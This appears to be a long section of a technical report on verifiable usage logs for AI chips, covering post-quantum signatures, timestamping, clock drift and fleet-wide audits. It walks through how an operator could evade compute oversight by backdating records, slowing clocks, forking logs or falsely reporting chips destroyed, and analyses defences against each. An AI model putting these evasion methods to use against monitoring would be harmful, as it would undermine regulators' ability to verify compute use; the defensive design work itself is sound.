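In April, NIST (2026) published a draft with six versions of SLH-DSA whose signatures are smaller and faster to check. Each key can safely make only 2²⁴ signatures, or 16.8 million, which would last 32 years at one a minute. An operator who could request five signatures a second would reach that limit in 39 days, so the unit should sign on its own schedule and refuse extra requests.

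SLH-DSA looks like the safer hash-based choice for an AI chip. Signing a daily checkpoint with it takes little time and storage, and a failure of rollback protection doesn't let the operator forge records. LMS suits a unit that has a reliable counter and needs shorter signatures. Cooper and colleagues say that stateful schemes aren't suitable for general use because the state is hard to manage, and they were considering signers who want to manage it properly, which a chip's operator may not.

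### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

Several discoveries in the second half of 2026 have made it harder to trust any one scheme for decades. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. No production system used HAWK.

In November, Anthropic released results on the type of lattice behind ML-DSA. The most prominent is a new quantum attack that has an advantage only at sizes far larger than those in use. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such findings, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even ML-DSA-44. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations but are still impractical.

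According to Ryan (2026) in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, the new attack gains an advantage only when the degree, the size of the algebraic structure it exploits, is extremely large. ML-DSA's degree is much smaller, fixed at 256. Ryan advises people who already use ML-DSA to change nothing for now, but says cryptographers should reassess its strength. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will affect practical systems.

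The results change the best choice for a long-lived log. In October, *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers* (Valsorda, 2026) recommended ML-DSA-44 for signatures in general. CIRG now recommends the highest security level that each application can support. For an hourly log, moving to ML-DSA-87 adds only about 2.2 KB per record.

The most serious disclosure came on December 5, when Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, revealed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, aren't an immediate threat to the public, and are unrelated to the lattice results. They didn't name the affected schemes or disclose their methods.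 Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to move faster too. Otto reports that the agency's advice included listing every public-key algorithm in use and deciding what to do about equipment that can't accept updates. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the agency warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

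### Making the algorithm replaceable

An AI chip with one signature scheme fixed in its circuits could become that kind of equipment. Designers can reduce the risk by putting the signing code in firmware, so that the chip maker can add a new scheme with a signed update. The scheme that verifies those updates must then stay secure longer than any other on the chip. Hash-based signatures suit this job, and Cooper and colleagues give firmware updates as an example of a sensible use for stateful schemes. The maker keeps track of which leaves have been used, while the chip only verifies signatures, which requires no state.

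Changing the signature scheme also requires a new key, and the verifier has to know that the new key belongs to the same chip. The old key can sign the new one, but that signature proves nothing if someone can already forge signatures under the old scheme. It is better to register two keys from the start, based on different mathematics, and have both sign every checkpoint. If one scheme fails, the key for the other can sign the replacement key.

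CIRG encourages such combinations, which cryptographers call hybrids. A hybrid of ML-DSA-87 and LMS would take about 7.5 KB per signature, slightly less than the smallest SLH-DSA signature. It would also limit the damage from a reused LMS leaf, since the operator could forge the LMS signature but not the ML-DSA one.

The manufacturer's certificate for the chip must also use a signature scheme that remains secure. If that scheme is broken, a forger can certify a chip that does not exist and give it keys for a secure scheme. If the unit's algorithms can be replaced, the operator might also try to switch it back to a weak one. The unit should therefore record every change of scheme and refuse to return to an earlier one, and the verifier should reject any checkpoint that does not carry both required signatures.

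### Renewing old signatures before they weaken

A new scheme protects only new records. To protect old ones, an archive can add a fresh timestamp while the old signatures are still sound. RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, sets out a format for this evidence. In a usage log, it could work as follows:

1. In 2027, a chip signs its records with scheme A.
2. In 2033, while scheme A is still secure, the archive hashes the records, signatures and certificates into a Merkle tree. A timestamp service, an outside party that signs a hash together with the date, signs the root with scheme B.
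3. In 2045, a verifier checks the timestamp and then the chip's signatures. Scheme A may be broken by then, but the timestamp proves that these signatures existed in 2033, when nobody could forge them.

Before scheme B weakens, a service timestamps the old timestamp using scheme C. This takes one signature for a fleet of any size, and nobody has to read the records again.

If the hash function itself is weakening, the archive has to rehash every record with a new one. A processor core that hashes 1 GB a second would need about 70 minutes to rehash a year of hourly records from 100,000 chips with ML-DSA-87 signatures. Itemised logs from the same fleet, at 10 KB a second per chip, would total 31.5 million GB over the year and take 1,000 such cores about nine hours.

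If the operator holds the only copy of the itemised records, it could let the evidence for them lapse by skipping a renewal. An agreement could treat records that the operator failed to renew as missing. The verifier already holds the checkpoints, so it can renew those itself.

Knowing when to renew is harder, because the first person to break a scheme may keep quiet. The two AI companies found their weaknesses months before they told the public, and another group could have found the same ones earlier. Renewing on a fixed schedule is therefore safer than waiting for news of an attack. If the archive timestamps the log every month, someone who secretly breaks scheme A can forge only records newer than the last timestamp.

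## Proving when a record was made

A hash chain proves that record 950 came before record 951, but not whether the chip wrote them an hour or a month apart. The times in each record come from the chip's own clock, and the signature proves only that the clock showed those times. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* (Just, 2017) distinguishes relative timestamps, which place a document before or after others, from absolute timestamps, which give a point in time. A usage log needs absolute timestamps as well as relative ones, because laws and treaties refer to calendar dates.

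Operators could have reasons to backdate or postdate records. If a halt on training took effect on Thursday, an operator that kept training would want to date Thursday's work to Wednesday. Under a yearly quota, an operator that had used up its allowance by December would want to date December's work to the following January.

### A record made between 12:00 and 12:10

An anchor gives the latest time a record could have been made. If an outside party received a checkpoint at 12:10, every record the checkpoint covers existed by then, so nobody can insert or backdate one afterwards.

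Proving that a record was made no earlier than a given time requires the record to contain something that nobody could have known before then. One source is a beacon, a public service that publishes a new random value at regular intervals.

1. At 12:00 the beacon publishes a 256-bit value.
2. The logging unit reads its counter, puts the running total and the beacon value into a record, and signs it.
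3. The operator sends a checkpoint that covers the record to an outside party, which receives it at 12:10.

The chance of guessing the value in advance was 1 in 2²⁵⁶, so the unit must have signed the record after 12:00. It must also have signed it by 12:10, whatever time its own clock showed. At its maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chip could do 6 × 10¹⁷ operations in those ten minutes, so the date of at most that much work remains uncertain.

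The operator carries both messages, so it can give the unit an old beacon value or send the checkpoint late. Either delay widens the range of possible times, but the true time still falls within it.

For a halt that begins at midnight, the verifier needs one record from before midnight and one from after. Suppose the unit made the first at some point between 23:45 and 23:55 and the second at some point between 00:05 and 00:15. Any work after the second record broke the halt. Work between the two records could have happened before or after midnight, but they are at most 30 minutes apart, so that work can't exceed 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip.

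Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, note that if time can pass between creating a document and stamping it, the stamp shows only that nobody backdated the document. To establish both the earliest and latest time the document could have been created, stamping has to be part of creating it. Their example is a telephone switch that cannot process a call without data from the previous one. In a usage log, the unit therefore has to add the beacon value when it reads the counter. If the operator's server added the value to the fleet's checkpoint instead, the value would date the checkpoint but not the records.

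### Thirty days offline

Suppose a chip loses its network connection, keeps working for 30 days, and then reconnects. All 720 hourly records contain the same beacon value, from before the disconnection, and reach the outside party in the same anchor. The chain puts the records in order, but the beacon and anchor alone show only that each was made sometime in that month. If 10,000 chips did this at the working rate, their records would cover 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the EU threshold.

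The chip's clock can narrow this down if the verifier knows how far it might drift. Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, a specification for a secure time protocol, give the limit on the clock's error after *d* seconds without contact:

maximum error = σ + *d*φ

Here σ is the error in the last outside reading, and φ is the largest error in the clock's speed. An ordinary quartz clock might run fast or slow by up to 20 parts per million. If the last reading was accurate to 10 seconds, the error after 30 days is at most 10 + 52 = 62 seconds.

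| Time since last contact | Range from beacon and anchor alone | Drift at 20 parts per million | Drift if the operator slows the clock by 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 0.07 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 1 day | 1 day | 1.7 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 30 days | 30 days | 52 seconds | 7.2 hours |

Comparing the clock again when the chip reconnects limits the possible timing error in the records made in between. If the clock is right on day 30, it was off by at most 26 seconds on day 15, because it had only 15 days to drift and another 15 to drift back. It could still have been wrong during the month, since an operator could slow it for two weeks and then speed it up.

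### Linked timestamps

Anchors depend on the outside party's honesty about dates. Haber and Stornetta looked for a way to keep a timestamping service from lying even if it wanted to. In their main scheme, a client sends the hash of a document, and the service signs a certificate:

*C*ₙ = (*n*, *t*ₙ, IDₙ, *y*ₙ, *L*ₙ)

The certificate contains its number, the time, the client's identity, the document's hash, and linking data. The linking data is the previous client's time, identity and hash, plus a hash of that client's linking data. The service later tells each client which client came next.

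The service can't postdate a certificate, because it doesn't yet know which requests will come just before it, and it can't backdate one, because other clients already hold the certificates that would have to contain it. Someone who doubts a date can ask the neighbouring clients for their certificates, then ask those clients' neighbours. Haber and Stornetta concluded that cheating would require a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

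An operator that lodges a checkpoint every day could, in August, replace the one from 3 March if the service agreed to help. The service would issue a new certificate with that date and link it to the certificate just before the operator's real one. If a challenger asked the client holding that earlier certificate who came next, the client would name the operator, as expected. The service would then link new requests to the false certificate, so that the chain seemed to continue normally. The attack needs no other accomplices and doesn't break the hash function. It succeeds because the challenger checks only the date on one certificate. A challenger who tried to follow the links from the false certificate to a real one from April would find no path.

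Publishing the chain's latest hash prevents the service from maintaining two branches. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with Surety's then-current hash in The New York Times. To change the history before a hash was published, a forger would have to change the copies of the newspaper in libraries. Witnesses who co-sign a log's checkpoints can provide the same protection every hour.

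Haber and Stornetta's second scheme needs no central service. The document's hash selects *k* people at random from a public directory, and each of them signs the hash with the date. To cheat, someone has to keep changing the document until its hash selects only accomplices. If half the people in the directory are corrupt, this takes about 2ᵏ attempts. A GPU could make the million attempts needed for *k* = 20 in a fraction of a second, so a scheme meant to resist an AI company would need a *k* closer to 100.

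They also suggest stamping a company's daily log instead of each document. By the time anyone knows which documents are incriminating, it is too late to change them. That would protect a usage log if a dispute arose years later over work that had seemed harmless. It helps less against an operator that plans from the start to hide a training run.

### Timestamping authorities

Most commercial timestamping is simpler and requires more trust. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, defines how an authority signs a document's hash together with the time. The signed reply, called a token, can also state how accurate the time is. The baseline policy in *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) requires accuracy of one second or better.

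The times on two timestamp tokens may be too close to establish which token came first. If one is stamped 12:00:00 and the other 12:00:01.5, each accurate to within one second, their possible times overlap. Under RFC 3161, the times must differ by more than the sum of the two accuracies to establish the order, unless one authority issued both tokens and guarantees their order.

The verifier has to trust that the authority's clock is accurate and that its key is secure, because anyone who steals the key can sign backdated tokens. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep an audit trail of every token it issues, or that clients get tokens from two authorities.

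A token is also weaker than an anchor, because an operator that had forked a chip's log could get valid tokens for both versions and later show whichever one it preferred. RFC 3161 forbids the authority from examining the hash beyond its length and type, or naming the requester in the token. The operator therefore has to send each token and its checkpoint to the verifier when it gets the token, rather than waiting for an inspection.

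### Roughtime

Roughtime lets a device find out the time without trusting any single server. The device sends a nonce, and the server signs a reply with the time and a radius, which is its stated maximum error. The server can combine many requests in a Merkle tree and sign them all at once.

The device queries at least three servers, run by different parties, and goes through the sequence twice. It makes each new nonce by hashing the previous server's reply with a random number, which proves the order of the replies. Suppose server A replies 12:00:00 with a radius of 3 seconds, and server B, queried next, replies 11:50:00 with the same radius. A's reply means the time was at least 11:59:57, and B's later reply means it was at most 11:50:03, so they can't both be correct. The device can publish the replies as proof that at least one server lied or failed.

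The second round catches errors that the first one misses. If the server with the slow clock had replied first, the two servers' times would be consistent with a ten-minute wait between replies. But when the device queries that server again, it returns a time earlier than the other server's, even though it replied later.

A logging unit could use the same exchange to date its log. It could make the nonce by hashing its latest record's hash together with a random number. The signed reply would then show that the record existed by the stated time, though a verifier would need the random number to check that the nonce came from that record. The unit could also copy the reply into its next record, which would prove that it made that record after the server replied, because nobody could have predicted the server's signature.

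The IETF, the internet's standards body, approved Roughtime on 17 March 2026 as an experimental specification rather than a full internet standard (McDonald 2026, *Document Action*). McDonald describes it as accurate to about 10 seconds and already widely deployed in cloud systems. On 30 March, the status page for Ladd and Dansarie's draft of the specification listed it as awaiting final editing before publication. The draft supports only one signature scheme, which uses elliptic curves, and Ladd and Dansarie say this version won't be secure against quantum computers. A log that relies on Roughtime replies for decades would need to renew them with newer timestamps.

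### Public beacons

The closing prices of several stocks are a simple example, given by Just, of an unpredictable public value. A record that contains them must have been made after the market closed, and the prices identify the day. But markets produce closing prices only once a day, and none at weekends, so an hourly log needs a purpose-built beacon.

If one organisation runs the beacon, it might know a value early and pass it to an operator, who could use it to make a record look newer than it was. Some beacons, such as drand, have several organisations produce each value jointly, so that a few dishonest members can't compute it in advance. Two rival states could also each publish a value and have the unit include both, so that each state would have to trust only its own.

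| Source of the date | What it proves about a record | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Linked timestamps with published hashes | Existed by the time of publication | That genuine copies of the publication survive |
| RFC 3161 token | Existed by the stated time | The authority's clock and key |
| Roughtime, used as above | Existed by one reply, and made after an earlier one | That the servers don't all collude |
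| Public beacon | Made after the value appeared | That nobody knew the value early |
| Chip's own clock | What the clock showed | The clock, its power supply and its tamper sensors |

### How an operator can bend a clock

A hardware clock counts the vibrations of an oscillator, usually a quartz crystal that vibrates 32,768 times a second. A typical crystal is most accurate near 25 °C and runs slower at higher or lower temperatures. At 65 °C it loses about 54 parts per million, or 2.4 minutes in 30 days. An operator who controls the cooling could cause this error without touching the chip, but an error this small would hide very little work.

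Replacing the crystal is a much greater threat. If the crystal is on the board, the operator can disconnect it and feed the chip pulses at any rate. At 90 per cent of the normal rate, the clock would lose three days in a month. The chip can compare the pulses with a second oscillator inside its own silicon, which is harder to replace, and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. But on-chip oscillators are less accurate, and their speed varies with temperature and supply voltage. If the alarm has to tolerate a 2 per cent difference, an operator could slow the pulses by 1 per cent, and the clock would lose 7.2 hours a month.

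The usage counts provide another check on the clock. If the clock runs at half speed, a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second appears to do 8 × 10¹⁴, which is still within an H100's limit. If the clock ran below 40 per cent of normal speed, the log would show more than the chip's maximum of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest correcting the clock continuously for temperature and pressure, and perhaps deleting the chip's private keys if the sensors report an anomaly. Deleting the keys seems too severe for a usage log, because a cooling failure could end an honest operator's log. A signed warning would preserve the evidence instead.

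Clocks also need power, which a battery can supply while the chip is off. When the battery fails, many clocks restart from a factory-set date, and a unit that trusted this date would put the wrong year on the records it signs. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the guarantee processor described above, calls for a clock covered by tamper detection, verified timestamps from an outside source, and a power source that works offline.

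### The TPM's clock

The TPM avoids some of these problems by not keeping calendar time. According to tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)*, its "clock" is the number of milliseconds it has been powered on since it was last cleared. A second value, "time", starts from zero at each power-on. The TPM reports both with the reset and restart counts described earlier, and the command documented in Arch Linux's *tpm2_gettime(1)* returns them with a signature.

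Suppose a verifier gets signed readings 30 days apart. If the machine ran throughout, the clock has gone up by 30 days and the reset count hasn't changed. If the machine was off for 20 days, the clock has gone up by only 10 days and the reset count has gone up by one. For a usage log, this would put an upper limit on how much work the chip could have done, but wouldn't show on which days it did the work.

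The machine's owner can also move this clock forward. The command for this, described in the Arch Linux manual page *tpm2_setclock(1)*, needs the owner's authorisation by default, and the owner of an AI server may be its operator. The reference code in *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014), from TCG, the industry group behind the TPM, rejects any value lower than the current one. After a 20-day shutdown, an operator could move the clock forward 20 days, and the verifier would see one restart but no missing time. A usage log's count of powered-on time should not have a command that moves it forward.

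A sudden power cut can also set the TPM's clock back, because the TPM saves its clock only at intervals. Android's copy of the reference code marks the clock as not "safe" after an unclean shutdown. A logging unit should similarly label any time that might repeat an earlier one.

### An honest reply that arrives late

The operator controls the network cable, so it can delay replies even from honest time servers. Suppose a server signs a reply at 12:00 and the operator holds it until 14:00. The signature is valid and the nonce is correct, so a unit that checks only these would set its clock two hours slow. If a halt began at 14:00, the chip's work over the next two hours would be timestamped before the halt.

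The unit can limit the effect of a delayed reply by timing the exchange with its own oscillator. If the reply gives 12:00:00 with a radius of 3 seconds and arrives 8 seconds after the request, the true time on arrival is between 11:59:57 and 12:00:11. Ladd and Dansarie have clients reject replies that take longer than a set maximum, and Adams and colleagues recommend the same for timestamps. With a limit of 10 seconds, the unit would reject a reply delayed by two hours.

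This defence depends on the oscillator, because an operator who slowed it a thousandfold during the exchange could make two hours look like 7.2 seconds. Comparing it with the on-chip oscillator would reveal such a large change, so the unit should do this during every exchange.

The operator can always block replies completely. It could also slow the clock, withhold new beacon values and send anchors late without creating a contradiction in the log. The verifier should therefore date work by the beacon values and anchors, and treat the chip's clock as supporting evidence. If a halt begins within a wide gap, the verifier can assume that the disputed work was done after the halt began unless the operator shows otherwise. The operator can avoid this problem by staying connected.

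### Rules after a power cut or a clock jump

It helps if the unit counts the seconds since startup in a counter that nobody can set, and separately stores an offset that converts the count to a date. Correcting the date then changes only the offset.

After a power cut, the unit should:

1. Continue the old sequence numbers and write a restart record that marks the date as unconfirmed, even if a battery kept the clock running.
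2. Query at least three time servers with new nonces, and reject slow replies.
3. Reject any time earlier than the latest server time already in the log, allowing for both servers' radii.
4. Put the accepted replies in a record, together with the new offset and its uncertainty.
5. If no acceptable reply arrives, keep counting operations and elapsed seconds, and label each record as unconfirmed until one does.

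Step 3 uses the servers' times rather than the chip's last reading, because a clock that had been running fast would otherwise make the unit reject the correct time.

While the chip is running, the unit should regularly compare its clock with the servers' clocks and respond according to the size of the difference.

| What the unit finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A difference that normal drift explains | Adjust the offset and note the change in the next record |
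| A larger difference, forwards or backwards | Write a correction record with both times and the servers' replies, then adopt the servers' time |
| Servers that contradict each other | Keep its own time, mark it as unconfirmed and save the replies as evidence |

The unit should never rewrite an earlier record to match a clock correction. If the clock jumps backward, two records may carry the same time, but their sequence numbers still give the right order.

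For example, a chip that checks the time daily might find that its clock is three minutes slow. That is an error of 2,083 parts per million, about 38 times what heating the crystal to 65 °C would cause. An inspector can't tell from the correction record whether the crystal is broken or was replaced, but can see which 24 hourly records have doubtful times and has a reason to look at the board.

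## Checking a fleet's logs and judging the gaps

A verifier that checks a large fleet will find missing records every day, even if the operator is honest. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs over 855 days and found that the average server was available 99.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 500 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would be unavailable at any moment. If 5,000 chips a year also fail permanently or leave service, the fleet loses about 14 a day.

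Some of these gaps come from the hardware that might do the logging. A designer could put a logging unit in the GPU System Processor, but this was the GPU component most prone to errors. Over 99 per cent of its errors put the GPU into an error state, and recovery required a reboot of the whole server. One such recovery took 23 hours.

### The checks, in order

Each check relies on the ones before it. A valid signature proves little if the key belongs to no registered chip, and a counter value proves little if modified firmware reported it. The verifier should therefore:

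1. Match the operator's chips to the inventory, a register of each chip's serial number, location and public keys.
2. Send every chip a fresh nonce. Each chip returns a signed reply with its latest hash, sequence number, running total and counter value.
3. Check each attestation report against the approved firmware, including any version that ran since the last check.
4. Verify the signatures and hash chain of all new records, and the consistency proof that links the new checkpoint to the last anchor.
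5. Compare each counter value with the length of that chip's log.
6. Use beacon values and anchors to find the earliest and latest possible time for each record.
7. Classify every gap that remains.

Most of the checking is quick. The fleet writes 2.4 million hourly records a day, and a processor core that verifies 10,000 signatures a second would finish a day's records in four minutes.

The inventory takes more effort, because every later step will miss a chip that was left out of it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering chips when they are manufactured. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require each country to update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

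Serial numbers alone are easy to fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. They allegedly smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. The paper suggests screening chips by serial number and then confirming their identity with an attestation from a powered-on chip. Step 2 applies a similar test to the whole fleet, since a replica can't sign a nonce. A signed reply doesn't show where the chip is, so the verifier still needs visits or another way to check locations.

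| What the verifier finds | Likely honest cause | Dishonest cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip on site but not in the register | Late paperwork | Undeclared chip | Register it, read its total and trace its history |
| No reply from a registered chip | Fault, repair or network outage | Chip sold, moved or working offline | Apply the rule for silence and ask again |
| Reply with an old nonce | Software resent a stored reply | Replay | Ask again, then treat as no reply |
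| Unapproved firmware | Late update | Firmware that undercounts | Mark the affected records as doubtful and inspect |
| Invalid signature | Damaged file | Edited record | Request another copy, then treat the record as missing |
| No consistency proof from the last anchor | Log server lost data | Rewritten history or a fork | Keep both checkpoints and collect the chips' own records |
| Counter one ahead of the log | Power cut between two writes | Deliberate power cut | Accept it, but count the cuts |
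| Counter several ahead of the log | Disk failure | Truncation or rollback | Charge for the missing records and inspect |
| Counter lower than at the last anchor | Unreported replacement of the flash chip | Cloned or reset counter | Inspect immediately |
| Wide range of possible times | Network outage | Delayed messages | Assume the less favourable date |

### Four classes of gap

The verifier has to judge how much work could have gone unrecorded during a gap and whether to suspect the operator. It helps to keep these judgements separate, because a believable excuse doesn't reduce the number of missing operations.

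| Class | Example | Operations to charge |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | An hourly record is missing, but the totals on either side survive | The exact difference between the totals |
| Bounded | The counter shows that 50 hourly records are missing, but no later total survives | 50 hours at the maximum speed, or 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Open | A chip has stopped replying | An amount that grows until the chip replies or the verifier confirms that it is dead |
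| Contradictory | A chip has signed two versions of one record | No reliable figure until an inspector has examined the chip |

The verifier loses only detail when a gap is covered. A contradiction needs investigation even if it involves a single record, because a well-made logging unit never signs two versions of the same record, even after a crash.

How suspicious open gaps are depends mostly on their number. At 5,000 losses a year, the fleet loses about 417 chips a month, and chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than 60. A month with 480 losses should happen less than once in 50 years if chips fail independently. But a bad batch or a cooling failure can disable many at once, so a high count justifies questions but doesn't prove cheating. An operator who cheats from the first month could make a high loss rate look normal, so the verifier should compare the rate with other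 operators' rates for the same model and with the chip maker's repair data.

Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare, which is a reason to give a chip that stops reporting a few days to resume before anyone visits. A refusal to cooperate is more suspicious. Shavit compares it to a refusal in a financial audit, which is itself a sign of guilt.

### How much work a lost chip can hide

If a fire destroys a chip and its counter, the operator can discard every record since the last anchor, so the amount it can hide is at most:

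hidden operations = chips lost × operations per second × seconds between anchors

For 5,000 losses a year at the working rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, this gives:

| Time between anchors | Hidden per chip | Hidden by 5,000 chips | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 158 per cent |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 52 per cent |
| One week | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 12 per cent |
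| One day | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 1.7 per cent |
| One hour | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 0.07 per cent |

With quarterly anchors, lost chips could hide more than a training run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶, about six times what those chips could hide in a quarter. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the European Commission had not committed to an update.

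Stricter rules would need more frequent anchors. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Weekly anchors would be slightly too infrequent to enforce the first limit, and only hourly anchors would be frequent enough for the second.

The quarterly figure is an upper bound because it assumes that every lost chip worked until just before its next anchor and that the operator hid all its work. Chips that fail at random fail halfway through the interval on average, which would halve the total to 7.9 × 10²⁴. The hidden work would also have to go into one model to cross a threshold. If 1,250 chips disappear each quarter, the operator can hide 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations per quarter. The operator would have to move a partly trained model from one group of chips to the next, and would not cross the EU threshold until the third quarter.

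The bound does depend on the chips' speed. At an H100's maximum of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it rises to 3.9 × 10²⁵.

It also assumes that a lost chip has stopped working. An operator could report a chip as destroyed, move it to another building and keep using it, and no anchor would limit what it did there. If the operator removed 5,000 chips this way at an even rate over a year, those chips would perform 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations by the end of the year, even with hourly anchors. Frequent anchoring therefore achieves little without a rule that makes the operator account for dead chips.

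The loss rate is uncertain too. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year in a group of 1,056 data-centre GPUs. At that rate, this fleet would replace 450 chips a year, and quarterly anchors would leave at most 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations unaccounted for. Other estimates are much higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or about 17,500 a year. These higher figures cover faults that a repair or restart can fix, so they are weak evidence of how many chips never return.

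### Charging for silence

One rule is to assume that a chip that stops reporting is working at full speed. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a similar rule for chips that must prove their location. If a chip replies so slowly that it could be somewhere forbidden, the regulator can assume that it is.

The estimate for a chip that stops reporting should assume it ran at maximum speed, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. If the estimate used the average rate, an operator could gain by running the chip faster than that. The estimate should also be provisional. When a chip comes back with its counter intact, its running total replaces the estimate, so an honest operator's usage isn't permanently overcounted because of the 500 chips that are temporarily out of action.

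For a dead chip, the verifier counts unexplained work from the last anchor until it accepts that the chip is dead. If that takes ten days on average, 5,000 dead chips add 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations a year to the fleet's unexplained work. This gives the operator a good reason to report failures promptly. But counting this work as use deters cheating only if extra use has consequences. A developer that already accepts the duties that apply above the EU threshold may not care about a higher total.

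### Demanding the dead chip

The draft treaty treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and forbids countries from destroying chips without oversight. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers an owner who falsely reports melting chips down. It proposes having inspectors or unattended cameras watch the process. Alternatively, the owner could be required to store dead chips until they would be obsolete anyway.

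The workload is manageable. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially at a central site, so five could check 5,000. An inspector can look for signs of tampering and, if the logging unit still works, get a final signed total. The unit may still be able to answer a nonce if memory has failed, for example. With that total, the verifier knows what the chip did between the last anchor and its failure.

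A completely dead chip can't sign anything, so an operator could keep a working chip and hand in a piece of scrap marked with its serial number. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office, and they warn of swapped serial numbers and replicas. The chip maker might be able to identify a dead chip from its fuses, but a bad enough fire would destroy those too.

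When a chip is sold, the seller should provide a final signed total, and the buyer should continue the same log. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the latest registered holder responsible for any chip that goes missing, so a seller who did not register the sale would still be responsible for the chip.

### Requiring contact

The strictest rule makes the chip stop working if it loses contact with the verifier. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design in which a regulator signs a licence for one chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. The chip counts down as it works and halts at zero unless it has another licence. If an inspection finds that chips are missing, the regulator stops issuing licences for them.

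Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an H100, the licence would last 6.8 days, and the chip could do 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations in that time at the working rate. If the regulator required a new checkpoint before issuing each licence, a chip that the operator had falsely reported as destroyed could keep working for about another week.

Petrie suggests storing several licences on the chip to avoid interruptions, but each spare licence would let a hidden chip run for another week. A chip also loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off, so a site with frequent power cuts would need more licences. Data centres without an internet connection can still get licences, because the owner can send in the chips' identity numbers and load the licences by hand.

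| Rule | Effect on a working chip reported as destroyed | Cost to an honest operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for silence | The chip keeps working while the charge grows | Extra recorded use until the verifier confirms each failure | Deters only operators who care about the total |
| Demand the dead chip | The operator can't produce it by the deadline | About 14 chips to hand over each day | Relabelled scrap and total destruction |
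| Require contact | The chip stops when its licences run out | A long loss of contact can stop a whole site | Someone else can switch the chips off |

The first two rules work well together. The charge starts at the last anchor and ends when the operator hands over the chip. Two rival states could probably agree on these rules more easily than on licences. For chips exported to a country where smuggling is common, a seller or government may also insist on licences.

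### Inspecting a sample in person

Remote checks can't detect a key that the operator has copied to a laptop, or a counter that it has cloned. Inspectors have to look for physical damage, but they don't need to visit every chip. If *m* of *N* chips show signs of tampering, the chance that a random sample of *s* chips includes at least one of them is about:

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)ˢ

Inspecting 373 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would give a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the roughly 800 that an operator would need to hide 10²⁵ operations in a year. A faster secret run would need more chips and so would be easier to catch. This assumes that an inspector can recognise tampering, which Shavit considers likely because most hardware attacks damage the chip.

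Shavit calculated how many inspections it would take to find a forbidden run by looking for its memory snapshots. In a fleet of this size, a 90 per cent chance of finding a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations would require 771 inspections a year, while a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would require only 60.

### Chips and work outside the log

Checking the logs can't reveal a chip that isn't in the inventory. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with undeclared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* looks at four states where the International Atomic Energy Agency investigated what turned out to be secret facilities. In three of the four states, the agency learned of the facilities mainly from intelligence services.

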